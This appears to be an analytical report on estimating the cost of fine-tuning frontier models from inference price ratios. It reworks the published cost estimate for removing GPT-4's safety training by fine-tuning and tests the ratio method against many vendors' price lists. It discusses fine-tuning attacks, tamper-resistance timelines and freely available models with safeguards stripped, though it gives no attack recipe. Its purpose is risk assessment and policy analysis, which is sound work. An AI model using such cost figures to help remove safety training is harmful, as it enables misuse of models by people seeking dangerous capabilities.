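# Inference price ratios as an estimate of the cost of fine-tuning a stronger AI model

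## What fine-tuning a model costs, and why people estimate it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a small set of examples. It changes how the model behaves and costs a small fraction of what building a model from scratch does. Businesses fine-tune chatbots to match their tone or forms, but the same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. People who study that risk want to know what fine-tuning costs on the newest and strongest models, but a company that sells answers from a new model may not sell fine-tuning of it until months later, if ever. They can instead estimate the cost by multiplying the cost of the same job on an older, cheaper model by the ratio of the two models' prices for generating text. The best-known estimate of this kind, from 2023, was that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4 would cost 30 times as much as fine-tuning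 its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email comes to about 400 tokens. Different models can split the same email differently. Companies charge by the token and usually quote a price per million tokens.

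The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what token it predicts next. Developers can change the model's output by adjusting these numbers, without rebuilding the model.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it has two stages. If someone pastes in a 5,000-token contract and asks for a summary, the model first processes the contract (prefill), then generates the summary one token at a time (sampling). Thinking Machines, an American company that sells fine-tuning of open-weight models, charges $6.00 per million tokens for prefill and $25.00 for sampling on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a large Chinese model, according to its price list, *Models & Pricing*. At those prices, processing the contract would cost three cents and generating a 400-token summary would cost one cent.

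Training sets the values of a model's weights. Software feeds the model a text, such as a recipe that stops after "add a pinch of", compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, "salt", and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, uses tens of trillions of tokens for today's leading models, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Fine-tuning is the same process on far less text. A furniture shop might fine-tune a chatbot on 500 old replies to customers so that it answers in the shop's style. A fine-tuning attack is fine-tuning intended to undo a model's safety training.

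Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight of a model, takes a great deal of memory when the model is large, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the method and tested it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. It cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Later experiments at Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but does worse on datasets too large for the added weights to absorb. Full fine-tuning typically needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running it, so anyone with enough chips to run a model has nearly enough to fine-tune it this way.

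In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, sends each token through 16 of its 896 "experts", according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active, meaning they are used for any single token. Thinking Machines sets its prices for these models by active parameters, so a larger model can cost less to train. Training on a million tokens costs $4.10 for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, and $1.18 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that uses only 3 billion.

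### Two ways to fine-tune, and how the bill comes about

The first way to fine-tune a model is to pay the company that owns it. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines. The customer can then use that copy but never receives the weights. OpenAI began selling this service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, before it offered fine-tuning for GPT-4. OpenAI automatically screens customers' files for unsafe material, so a customer willing to pay may still be unable to fine-tune the model.

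A company can also close its fine-tuning service, which can leave its newer models without a published training price. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's current price list, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's inference price as $8.00 per million input tokens and $40.00 per million output tokens, but lists no training price for any GPT-6 model. The only text models with a training price are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI is retiring.

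The other way is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune. The user supplies or rents the hardware and pays for chip time by the hour rather than by the token. Nobody inspects the training file, which Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, count among the main differences between downloadable models and paid services. Firms such as Thinking Machines and Together AI offer a middle option, fine-tuning open-weight models on their own machines for customers at a published price per token.

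Where a service charges by the token, the arithmetic is short:

cost = tokens in the file × passes over the file × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

A pass over the whole file is called an epoch, and fine-tuning jobs commonly run several. The furniture shop's 500 replies average 400 tokens each, so its file has 200,000 tokens, and three epochs make 600,000 training tokens. OpenAI lists a price of $5.00 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, so the job costs $3.00. On GPT-4.1, at $25.00 per million, it costs $15.00.

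According to Together AI's *Pricing*, the bill also includes the tokens in any validation file, which holds examples the customer keeps back to test the model during training, multiplied by the number of tests. If the shop held back 20,000 tokens and tested three times, it would pay for 660,000 tokens in all. The rate depends on the size of the model and on whether the customer chooses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Together AI charges at least $4.00 for a job on most models, which is more than the shop's job cost on GPT-4.1 mini. It bills separately, by the minute, for hosting the finished model on a dedicated machine.

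The price of training can also depend on the maximum length of the examples. Thinking Machines charges $4.84 per million training tokens for Kimi-K2.6 when examples can be up to about 32,000 tokens long, and $15.40, more than three times as much, when they can be up to about 128,000. Its prefill and sampling prices for that model are the same in both cases. Anyone who divides one model's price by another's therefore has to check that the two prices are for the same thing.

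Not every service charges by the token. Microsoft used to charge for fine-tuning by the hour, but it switched to a price per token because customers had no easy way to predict how long a job would run. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a charge of $100 per hour for o4-mini. In this method, the model generates answers and software scores them. The calculations in this report are for ordinary fine-tuning on a file of examples unless stated otherwise.

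### Who wants the figure

One reason to estimate the cost of fine-tuning is to judge who could afford to misuse a model. Chan and colleagues argue that the groups who might do so differ in their motives and costs, so cheaper fine-tuning would make misuse worthwhile for some that would otherwise not have bothered. They acknowledge that it also helps defenders, for instance in finding software flaws before attackers do, which weakens the argument. They think the net effect still favours misuse, but describe the balance between attack and defence as very uncertain. They also list benefits of cheap fine-tuning, including safety research at poorly funded universities and models for minority languages.

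The cost of fine-tuning matters to developers when they decide whether to release a model's weights, which they cannot undo. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Only the developer can run that experiment before a model's release, so policymakers and outside researchers are the people most likely to estimate the cost from prices instead.

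For a model that stays closed, the estimate describes what fine-tuning would cost if the company sold that service or if the weights leaked. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's finding that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An estimate for a closed model today may therefore also be a rough guess at the cost of fine-tuning a comparable open model next year.

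The cost also determines how much time a safeguard gives defenders. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an attacker with $10,000 and defenders who want three years to prepare. Because computing gets cheaper, undoing the safeguard must cost more than $10,000 today if it is still to cost $10,000 in three years. Better hardware alone cuts the cost by a factor of 1.4 a year, or about 2.7 over three years, so undoing the safeguard must cost about $27,000 now. With better algorithms included, the post uses a factor of 4.2 a year, or about 74 over three years, which raises the required cost to over $700,000. The post puts the cost of undoing the best safeguard it considers at around $200, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

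The higher rate is doubtful because it rests on estimates of how fast the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling, and it is far from clear that fine-tuning one fixed model gets cheaper at the same pace. Even so, the calculation shows how much an error in the starting figure matters. If the cost estimate is three times too high, the safeguard expires about nine months earlier than planned at the 4.2 rate, and more than three years earlier at the 1.4 rate.

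Compute costs may also be a weak barrier. According to the same post, a group able to pay for laboratory work on a biological weapon would be unlikely to give up because fine-tuning costs $10,000. Fine-tuning costs matter most for plans that are otherwise cheap.

### Money, skill and chance of success

People often ask how "difficult" it is to fine-tune a model for some purpose, but "difficult" can mean at least three things, and one can increase without the others increasing.

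Money is the easiest to quantify, as in the furniture shop's $3.00. Skill means knowing how to prepare the file, choose the settings and notice when training has gone wrong. A paid service handles much of this, while a person with rented chips has to handle it alone. People can also buy some of the skill they lack. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not build their own. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that as AI systems get better at engineering, an attacker can hand that work to them, until cost is nearly the only barrier left. With open-weight models, one skilled person can do the work for many unskilled ones. Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of versions online that have had their safety training removed and that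 anyone can download.

A service charges for training tokens whether or not the training achieves what the customer wanted, so the price per token doesn't account for the chance of failure. In *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI warned ordinary customers that GPT-4 might take more work than GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning improved it much. The price per token doesn't include that extra work, but it can raise the total cost. If each attempt costs $15 and has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others, the average spending up to and including the first success is $75. Safeguards also tend to wear away gradually, so two researchers may set different thresholds for success and report different costs for the same model.

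An estimate from prices covers only money. It uses the inference price ratio, which is the stronger model's price per token divided by the cheaper model's, for the same kind of token. If a new model's output costs $20 per million tokens and an older model's costs $2, the ratio is 10. If a fine-tuning job costs $15 on the older model, the estimate for the new one is $150. If the company later sold fine-tuning of the new model at four times the old training price, the job would actually cost $60, and the estimate would have been 2.5 times the actual cost.

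The multiplication is simple, but it relies on four assumptions. First, the ratio of the two models' prices has to match the ratio of their running costs. Second, the ratio of their running costs has to match the ratio of their training costs. Third, the stronger model has to need the same amount of training as the weaker one to change its behaviour. Fourth, other costs, such as preparing data or repeating failed attempts, have to be small or grow in the same proportion. The estimate's reliability depends on how often these assumptions hold and how large the error is when one fails.

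## The 2023 estimate for GPT-4, step by step

Zhan, Fang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo GPT-4's safety training (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. The team first released the paper in November 2023 and included an estimate of the total cost using commercially available tools.

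One of those tools, GPT-4 fine-tuning, was not yet on sale to the public, though the team had already used it while working with OpenAI. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) had described an experimental programme for fine-tuning GPT-4, open to applications from some customers who were already fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but gave no price. So the team knew how much training the job took and lacked only a price for it.

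### From $0.008 to $63.18

OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5. Zhan and colleagues multiplied that by 30, which they called "the cost differential for generation" between the two models:

$0.008 × 30 = $0.24 per 1,000 training tokens

That is $240 per million tokens, against the $90 that OpenAI later charged.

The training file held 87,743 tokens, or about 66,000 words. One pass over it at the estimated price would cost $21.06. The team's figure for the GPT-4 job is $63.18, three times as much, which implies three passes:

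87,743 × 3 = 263,229 training tokens

263,229 × $0.24 ÷ 1,000 = $63.17

263,229 × $0.008 ÷ 1,000 = $2.11

The paper gives $63.18 for GPT-4 and $2.10 for GPT-3.5, so each result is a cent off, probably because of rounding. OpenAI's default settings at the time also point to three passes. Its notebook for predicting customers' bills, *Data preparation and analysis for chat model fine-tuning* (2023), uses three passes for any file of between 26 and 8,333 examples, and the team's file had a few hundred. Very small files get more passes. By default, OpenAI would train on the notebook's five-example, 4,306-token sample file 20 times and charge for 86,120 tokens, almost as many as one pass over the team's file.

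The GPT-3.5 price was $0.008 per 1,000 tokens. A figure of $0.080 is a decimal-point error, which would raise thirty times the price from $0.24 to $2.40 and the cost of the GPT-3.5 job from $2.10 to about $21. OpenAI listed the $0.008 price when it launched the service and gave the example of a 100,000-token file, which would cost $2.40 to train on for three passes. The team's file was about an eighth smaller, so its bill was about an eighth lower.

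### The other $180

Fine-tuning was the last of four steps in the estimate. The first three produced the training file and cost about $180, regardless of which model would be trained on it.

| Item | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the examples | $135 | $135 |
| Generating and filtering responses | about $45 | about $45 |
| Fine-tuning | $2.10 | $63.18 |
| Total | about $182 | about $243 |

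Zhan and colleagues round the GPT-4 total up to "under $245". Fine-tuning makes up about 26% of it.

The largest item, $135, is an extrapolation. Assistants paid $17 an hour had written some of the examples in about an hour. The rest came from earlier published work, so the team scaled up the $17 in proportion to the number of examples. They called this the hardest part of the cost to estimate. For the responses, they assumed a rented chip at $6.50 an hour that generated 120 tokens a second. At that speed, generating as many tokens as the entire training file contains would take about 12 minutes and cost $1.32. Most of the $45 must therefore have gone on filtering, at $0.08 per response.

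Two scaled-up figures, the $135 and the $63.18, make up about four fifths of the $243. "Under $245" therefore sounds more precise than it is, though the total isn't necessarily wrong.

### Why 30 and not 20

OpenAI charged separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the answer). In October 2023, a user's table in *Cost of Fine Tuned Model Usage*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, listed GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at $1.50 and $2. The inference price ratio was therefore 20 for input and 30 for output. Zhan and colleagues used the output ratio.

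The input ratio would have given an estimated GPT-4 training price of $0.16 per 1,000 tokens and a total of about $42 for the fine-tuning job. Using that ratio is defensible because fine-tuning, like prefill, processes text that already exists.

A customer's bill would give a ratio between the two. Summarising a 3,000-token contract in 300 tokens would have cost 10.8 cents on GPT-4 and 0.51 cents on GPT-3.5, a ratio of 21. Writing a 1,000-token story from a 50-token prompt would have given a ratio of nearly 30.

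The input ratio also changed twice in 2023, while GPT-4's price stayed the same. An early OpenAI price list shows GPT-3.5 at a flat $2 per million tokens. OpenAI cut the input price to $1.50 in June (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023) and to $1 in November with a new version of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo price (input / output, per million tokens) | Input ratio | Output ratio | Estimated GPT-4 fine-tuning bill |
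|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023: $2 / $2 | 15 | 30 | $32 or $63 |
| From June 2023: $1.50 / $2 | 20 | 30 | $42 or $63 |
| New version, November 2023: $1 / $2 | 30 | 30 | $63 |

An estimate for GPT-4 based on the input price ratio would have doubled within the year because OpenAI cut the price of a different model. The output price ratio happened to stay the same.

The ratios also depend on which versions are compared. OpenAI sold variants of both models that accepted longer prompts, at double the standard price. Comparing the long variants with each other gives 20 and 30 again, but dividing the standard GPT-4 price by the long GPT-3.5 price gives 10 and 15. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo, the cheaper and more capable successor that OpenAI announced that November, with the new GPT-3.5 also gives 10 and 15. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 had its own, much higher inference prices, $12 and $16 in October.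 Dividing by those prices gives 2.5 for input and 3.75 for output, which would put the GPT-4 job at between $5 and $8.

Zhan and colleagues were arguing that an individual could afford the fine-tuning, so choosing a ratio of 30 over 20 was cautious because it raised their cost estimate. The same choice would not be cautious for someone arguing that a model is too expensive for most people to misuse, since an inflated ratio would make that case look stronger than it is.

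### The general form

The same sum can be written for any fine-tuning job:

total cost = data and labour + (training tokens × training price × number of attempts) + cost of access

For the GPT-4 job, data and labour came to $180, the middle term to $63.18 with a single attempt, and access to nothing.

Data and labour can cost far more than training. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rents for $1.75 an hour. The paper cites a cost of 50 cents to a dollar for a person to label one example, or $5,000 to $10,000 for all 10,000. Having an AI model label them would cost between $10 and $100.

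Fine-tuning services bill for the middle term, and the price in that term depends on the seller's billing method as well as on the model. *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a GPT-3.5 job with 45,000 tokens and three passes. The job cost $67.50 when Microsoft charged by the hour and would have cost $1.08 under the per-token price that replaced it. The post warns that a customer's token count may not exactly match the billed count.

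The GPT-4 estimate includes only one attempt because the team priced a repeat of a job they already knew would work. Someone starting from scratch may have to try many settings first. *COSMOS* (2025), which proposes a way to predict fine-tuning results without running every option, describes a large job on GPT-4o with about 71 million tokens per pass. At $25 per million tokens, one pass costs about $1,800, but searching for the best settings raises the total to about $979,500, the price of some 550 passes. The paper's method cuts that to about $39,670. Few jobs are this large, and the GPT-4 team's file was some 800 times smaller.

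The cost of access is what a customer must spend to be allowed to run the job. Setting it to zero made sense when OpenAI was expected to open up the service, but it makes less sense now that OpenAI has closed the service to new customers. For a closed model with no fine-tuning service, the cost of access would have to include the cost of obtaining the weights, which can't be estimated from price lists.

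### The four assumptions

The ratio estimate fills in one missing number in this formula, the training price of the stronger model, and copies everything else from the cheaper model. For the result to be right, the four assumptions named earlier have to hold:

1. Prices track the cost of running a model. If GPT-4 cost OpenAI only 20 times as much to run as GPT-3.5, and the rest of the 30 was a higher profit margin, the estimate is 1.5 times too high. Predicting a list price for training, as opposed to its cost, also requires similar margins on training the two models.
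2. Training costs scale as running costs do. A model that costs 30 times as much to run must also cost 30 times as much per token to train.
3. The stronger model needs the same amount of training. Zhan and colleagues charged both models for the same number of tokens, and they had fine-tuned both, so they had some evidence for this. For a model that nobody outside its developer has fine-tuned, it is a guess.
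4. Everything else stays equal, including the data, the number of attempts and the cost of access.

Errors in the first three assumptions multiply, so they can cancel out. Suppose GPT-4's higher margin made the estimate 1.5 times too high, but GPT-4 also needed 1.5 times as many training tokens. The $63.18 estimate would then be exactly right even though two of the assumptions were false. One accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on the next pair of models, where the margin and the amount of training may differ in other ways.

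## Checking the ratio against published fine-tuning prices

Several companies list both inference and fine-tuning prices for more than one model, so anyone can check the ratio estimate against what they charge. The training price ratio is the stronger model's price per training token divided by the cheaper model's. The error factor is the inference price ratio divided by the training price ratio. An error factor of 1 means the estimate is exact, 3 means it is three times the real price, and 0.5 means it is half the real price.

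This comparison tests the first two assumptions together, that prices track running costs and that training costs scale as running costs do. It doesn't test whether a stronger model needs more training, because it compares only prices per token, not the number of tokens a job takes.

### GPT-4

OpenAI later priced fine-tuning at $90 per million training tokens for GPT-4 and $8 for GPT-3.5. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, charged $80 and $8 when it moved to per-token billing in June 2024, according to AliciaFrame. The training price ratio was 11.25 at OpenAI and 10 at Microsoft, compared with the 30 that Zhan and colleagues had assumed.

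Their fine-tuning job used 263,229 training tokens, which would have cost $23.69 at OpenAI's price or $21.06 at Microsoft's. Their estimate of $63.18 was therefore too high by a factor of 2.7 or 3.0, respectively.

The mistake made their $243 total only 19% too high, because about $180 of it was for data and labour. At OpenAI's price, the total would have been about $204.

The input price ratio of 20 would have given a closer estimate of $160 per million tokens. Later prices would have given worse estimates. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed GPT-4 at $30 for input and $60 for output, but by then it sold a later version of GPT-3.5 at $0.50 and $1.50, which gives ratios of 60 and 40. GPT-3.5's training price was still $8, so the estimate for GPT-4 would have risen to $480 or $320 per million tokens, against a real price of $90.

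Microsoft's old hourly rates suggest a much smaller gap between the two models. An hour of training cost $102 for GPT-4 and $45 for the standard GPT-3.5, a ratio of 2.3. But job costs have the same ratio only if both models take equally long to train on the same file, and training time could depend on many things besides the file. AliciaFrame describes two jobs on different versions of GPT-3.5, one that processed 135,000 tokens in an hour and a half and another that processed 2.2 million in an hour and a quarter. At Microsoft's hourly rates, GPT-4 would have cost ten times as much per token as GPT-3.5 if it had taken about 4.4 times as long on the same file.

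The same change in billing had an even larger effect on the price ratio between two older OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Training davinci-002 cost 1.2 times as much as training babbage-002 when billed by the hour, and 15 times as much when billed by the token. The models themselves didn't change, so even the "true" ratio depends partly on how the seller bills.

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, it recommended the model over GPT-4 because it was "more than 10x cheaper for inference and 3x cheaper to train". Those figures imply an error factor of more than 3, but the inference figure fits only input tokens. GPT-4 cost 12 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 6 times as much for output. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives a training price of $25 per million tokens, so training GPT-4 cost 3.6 times as much. The error factor is 3.3 with input prices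 and 1.7 with output prices.

Here the newer model, GPT-4o, was the cheaper one, and the ratio underestimates its training price. Dividing GPT-4's training price of $90 by the inference price ratio of 6 gives $15, but the actual price was $25. When inference prices differ more than training prices do, the ratio exaggerates the gap in training prices, whichever model's price it is used to estimate.

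### Results for other models

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the prices needed for the same check on Google's models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists them for Meta's Llama 2. Together AI, Thinking Machines and Fireworks (another host of open-weight models) also publish both fine-tuning and inference prices.

The table gives 23 comparisons, ordered from the largest overestimate to the largest underestimate. The ratios and error factors were calculated for this report from the sellers' price lists. They use output prices, as Zhan and colleagues did, for the model before fine-tuning. The dates are those of the price lists, and some of the models are much older.

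| Seller | Pair | Date | Inference price ratio | Training price ratio | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Gemini 1.5 Flash → 2.5 Flash | Aug 2026 | 8.3 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Fireworks | GLM 5.3 Flash → Kimi K3 | Dec 2026 | 30 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 Pro | Aug 2026 | 2 | 0.31 | 6.4 |
| Fireworks | GLM 5.3 Flash → GLM 5.3 | Dec 2026 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Microsoft | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 (inference at OpenAI's 2023 prices) | June 2024 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
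| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 (inference at 2023 prices) | 2024 | 30 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | Sept 2026 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | Sept 2026 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Fireworks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 → Kimi K3 | Dec 2026 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → 2.5 Flash | Aug 2026 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → 3.5 Flash | Aug 2026 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
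| Google Cloud | Gemini 1.5 Flash → 1.5 Pro | Aug 2026 | 16.7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → GPT-4 | 2024 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano → GPT-4.1 | Sept 2026 | 20 | 16.7 | 1.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small → Inkling | Nov 2026 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | Sept 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 2.5 Pro | Aug 2026 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
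| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite → 2.0 Flash | Aug 2026 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| AWS | Llama 2 13B → 70B | 2026 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 0.48 |
| Together AI | gpt-oss-120B → GLM-5.2 | Nov 2026 | 7.3 | 16 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI | babbage-002 → davinci-002 | Sept 2026 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Together AI | Qwen3.5 9B → gpt-oss-120B | Nov 2026 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.33 |
| Fireworks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 → GLM 5.3 Flash | Dec 2026 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 0.23 |

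Of the 23 estimates, 14 are too high, two are about right and seven are too low. The median error factor is 1.7. Just under half of the estimates are within a factor of two of the real price, and 17 are within a factor of three, including two that are off by exactly that factor. The error for GPT-4 is therefore larger than usual but not exceptional.

The estimate tends to be too high when the inference price ratio is large and too low when it is small. In 14 comparisons the ratio is 6 or more, and the estimate is too high in 13 of them. In the other nine the ratio is 5 or less, and the estimate is too low in six. Arithmetic alone would produce some of this pattern. A ratio can be large because the stronger model really is much more expensive to serve, or because one of the two prices is unusual for reasons unrelated to training, and the largest ratios are more likely to include unusual prices.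 An estimate based on a ratio of 30 is therefore probably too high, though these comparisons are too few and too varied to determine by how much.

For Together AI, by contrast, the ratio estimate is too low. The company charges $2.50 per million tokens to fine-tune gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and $40.00 for GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model for which the ratio would have predicted $18.33. Small jobs are subject to minimum charges of $6 for gpt-oss-120B and $60 for GLM-5.2. The furniture shop's 600,000 training tokens would come to $1.50 and $24 at the listed rates, so the shop would pay the minimum on both models, and its bill would be ten times as high for GLM-5.2.

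For Llama 2, AWS lists inference prices for the chat versions and training prices for the original pretrained versions, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The training price ratio of 5.4 is almost exactly the ratio of the two models' sizes (70 billion parameters to 13 billion), while the inference price ratio is less than half that.

### Which inference price to use

Input prices would have given better estimates overall than output prices. With input prices, the estimate moves closer to the real price in ten of the 23 comparisons, moves further away in two, and changes by less than a tenth in the other eleven. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Flash, the training price ratio is 3.3, which is close to the input ratio of 3 but only about half the output ratio of 6.3. The main exception is Together AI's Qwen3.5 9B, which costs slightly more than gpt-oss-120B for input ($0.17 against $0.15) but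 less than half as much for output. Based on input prices, gpt-oss-120B should be slightly cheaper to fine-tune than Qwen3.5 9B, but it costs over seven times as much.

Discounts can also change the ratio. OpenAI's batch service, for customers who can wait for their answers, halves the price of GPT-4 but not of the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The ratio of their batch prices is therefore 15, half the ratio at standard prices, and the error factor is 1.3.

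Another candidate is the price of running a model after fine-tuning, which OpenAI sets higher than the ordinary price. GPT-4.1 costs 5 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini to run in its ordinary form and 3.75 times as much after fine-tuning, according to OpenAI. The training price ratio is 5, so in this case the ordinary price does better. In four other OpenAI pairs the price for fine-tuned copies comes closer:

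| Pair | Ratio, ordinary model | Ratio, fine-tuned copy | Training price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | 30 | 15 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 16.7 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano → GPT-4.1 | 20 | 15 | 16.7 |
| babbage-002 → davinci-002 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The ratio of 15 for GPT-4 relies on GPT-3.5's later price of $6 per million output tokens. At the 2023 price of $16, the ratio would have been 5.6, and the estimate would have been half the real fine-tuning price.

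The price of running fine-tuned copies of a model rarely helps in practice. A company that doesn't sell fine-tuning of a model has no reason to publish this price. Google charges the same for tuned and ordinary versions of its older models, and 1.5 times as much for tuned versions from Gemini 3 onwards. When two models have the same markup, the ratio between their tuned prices is the same as the ratio between their ordinary prices.

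### Fireworks

Fireworks sells inference through its ordinary service, which runs prompts on machines shared by many customers, and through its training service. The training service lets customers run their own training, and charges separately for prefill, sampling and training on each model. The two services charge very different prices for generating text with the same model, so we can calculate the ratio estimate from each and compare the results. The table gives December 2026 prices in dollars per million tokens, and the last two columns are our own calculations.

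| Model | Ordinary output | Sampling in training service | Training | Training ÷ ordinary output | Training ÷ sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.00 | 27.11 | 32.55 | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4.25 | 15.48 | 18.58 | 4.4 | 1.20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.40 | 12.15 | 14.58 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.50 | 7.41 | 8.89 | 17.8 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 4.98 | 4.2 | 1.38 |
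| Muse Glimmer 30B | – | 4.88 | 5.86 | – | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | – | 5.595 | 4.103 | – | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 1.44 | 2.32 | – | 1.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | – | 1.335 | 2.14 | – | 1.60 |

The ratio estimate is exact when training costs the same multiple of inference for both models. Measured against ordinary output prices, that multiple ranges from 2.2 to 17.8. Measured against sampling prices, it is 1.2 for five of the nine models and between 0.73 and 1.61 for the other four.

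The difference is clearest for GLM 5.3 Flash and the larger GLM 5.3. The ordinary output price of GLM 5.3 is 8.8 times that of Flash, which gives an estimated training price of $78 per million tokens, but the actual price is $14.58. The ratio of the two models' sampling prices is 1.64, the same as the ratio of their training prices. Assuming that both models cost the same to train would have given a much closer estimate than using ordinary inference prices.

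GLM 5.3 Flash is cheaper than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 for ordinary output ($0.50 against $1.20) but more expensive to train ($8.89 against $4.98), so a user who chose between them by inference price would pay more for fine-tuning. Multiplying DeepSeek's training price by the ratio of the output prices gives an estimate of $2.08 for training GLM 5.3 Flash, less than a quarter of the real price.

All three of Fireworks' worst results in the main table involve GLM 5.3 Flash. The estimate works tolerably well among the four other Fireworks models with both inference and training prices, where it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two. GLM 5.3 Flash's training price also depends on the seller. Thinking Machines charges $5.58 to train it and $14.58 to train GLM 5.3 (the same as Fireworks), a ratio of 2.6. Even at those prices, the inference price ratio of 8.8 would be more than three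 times too high.

The sampling prices are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they may not be set independently of the training prices. The five models at 1.2 have training prices from $5.86 to $32.55, and a multiple that stays constant over that range looks like a pricing rule. Fireworks may well set one price by multiplying the other, or set both from the same estimate of its costs. Thinking Machines also seems to use pricing rules. It charges about 0.88 times as much for training as for sampling on eight mixture-of-experts models at their shortest maximum length, and about 1.2 times as much on its own Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its prices for GLM 5.3 Flash and GLM 5.3 fit no such rule, since sampling costs 5.8 times as much on the larger model and training costs 2.6 times as much.

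Sampling prices are also of little use for prediction, because this kind of service lists a model's training price alongside its sampling price. They do suggest where the ratio estimate goes wrong. At Fireworks, most of the error arises in going from ordinary output prices to the training service's own prices for generating text, and much less in going from those to training prices.

### From one generation to the next

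Most pairs in the main table consist of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. But people usually use the ratio to estimate the cost of moving from an older model to a newer one, and Google's prices show that the estimate can be badly wrong in that case.

Google prices Gemini 1.5 inference by the character. At roughly four characters to a token, Gemini 1.5 Flash costs about $0.30 per million output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash costs $2.50, or 8.3 times as much. Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash costs $8 per million tokens, so the ratio estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about $67, but Google charges $5. For the larger Pro models, the estimate is $160 and the actual price is $25.

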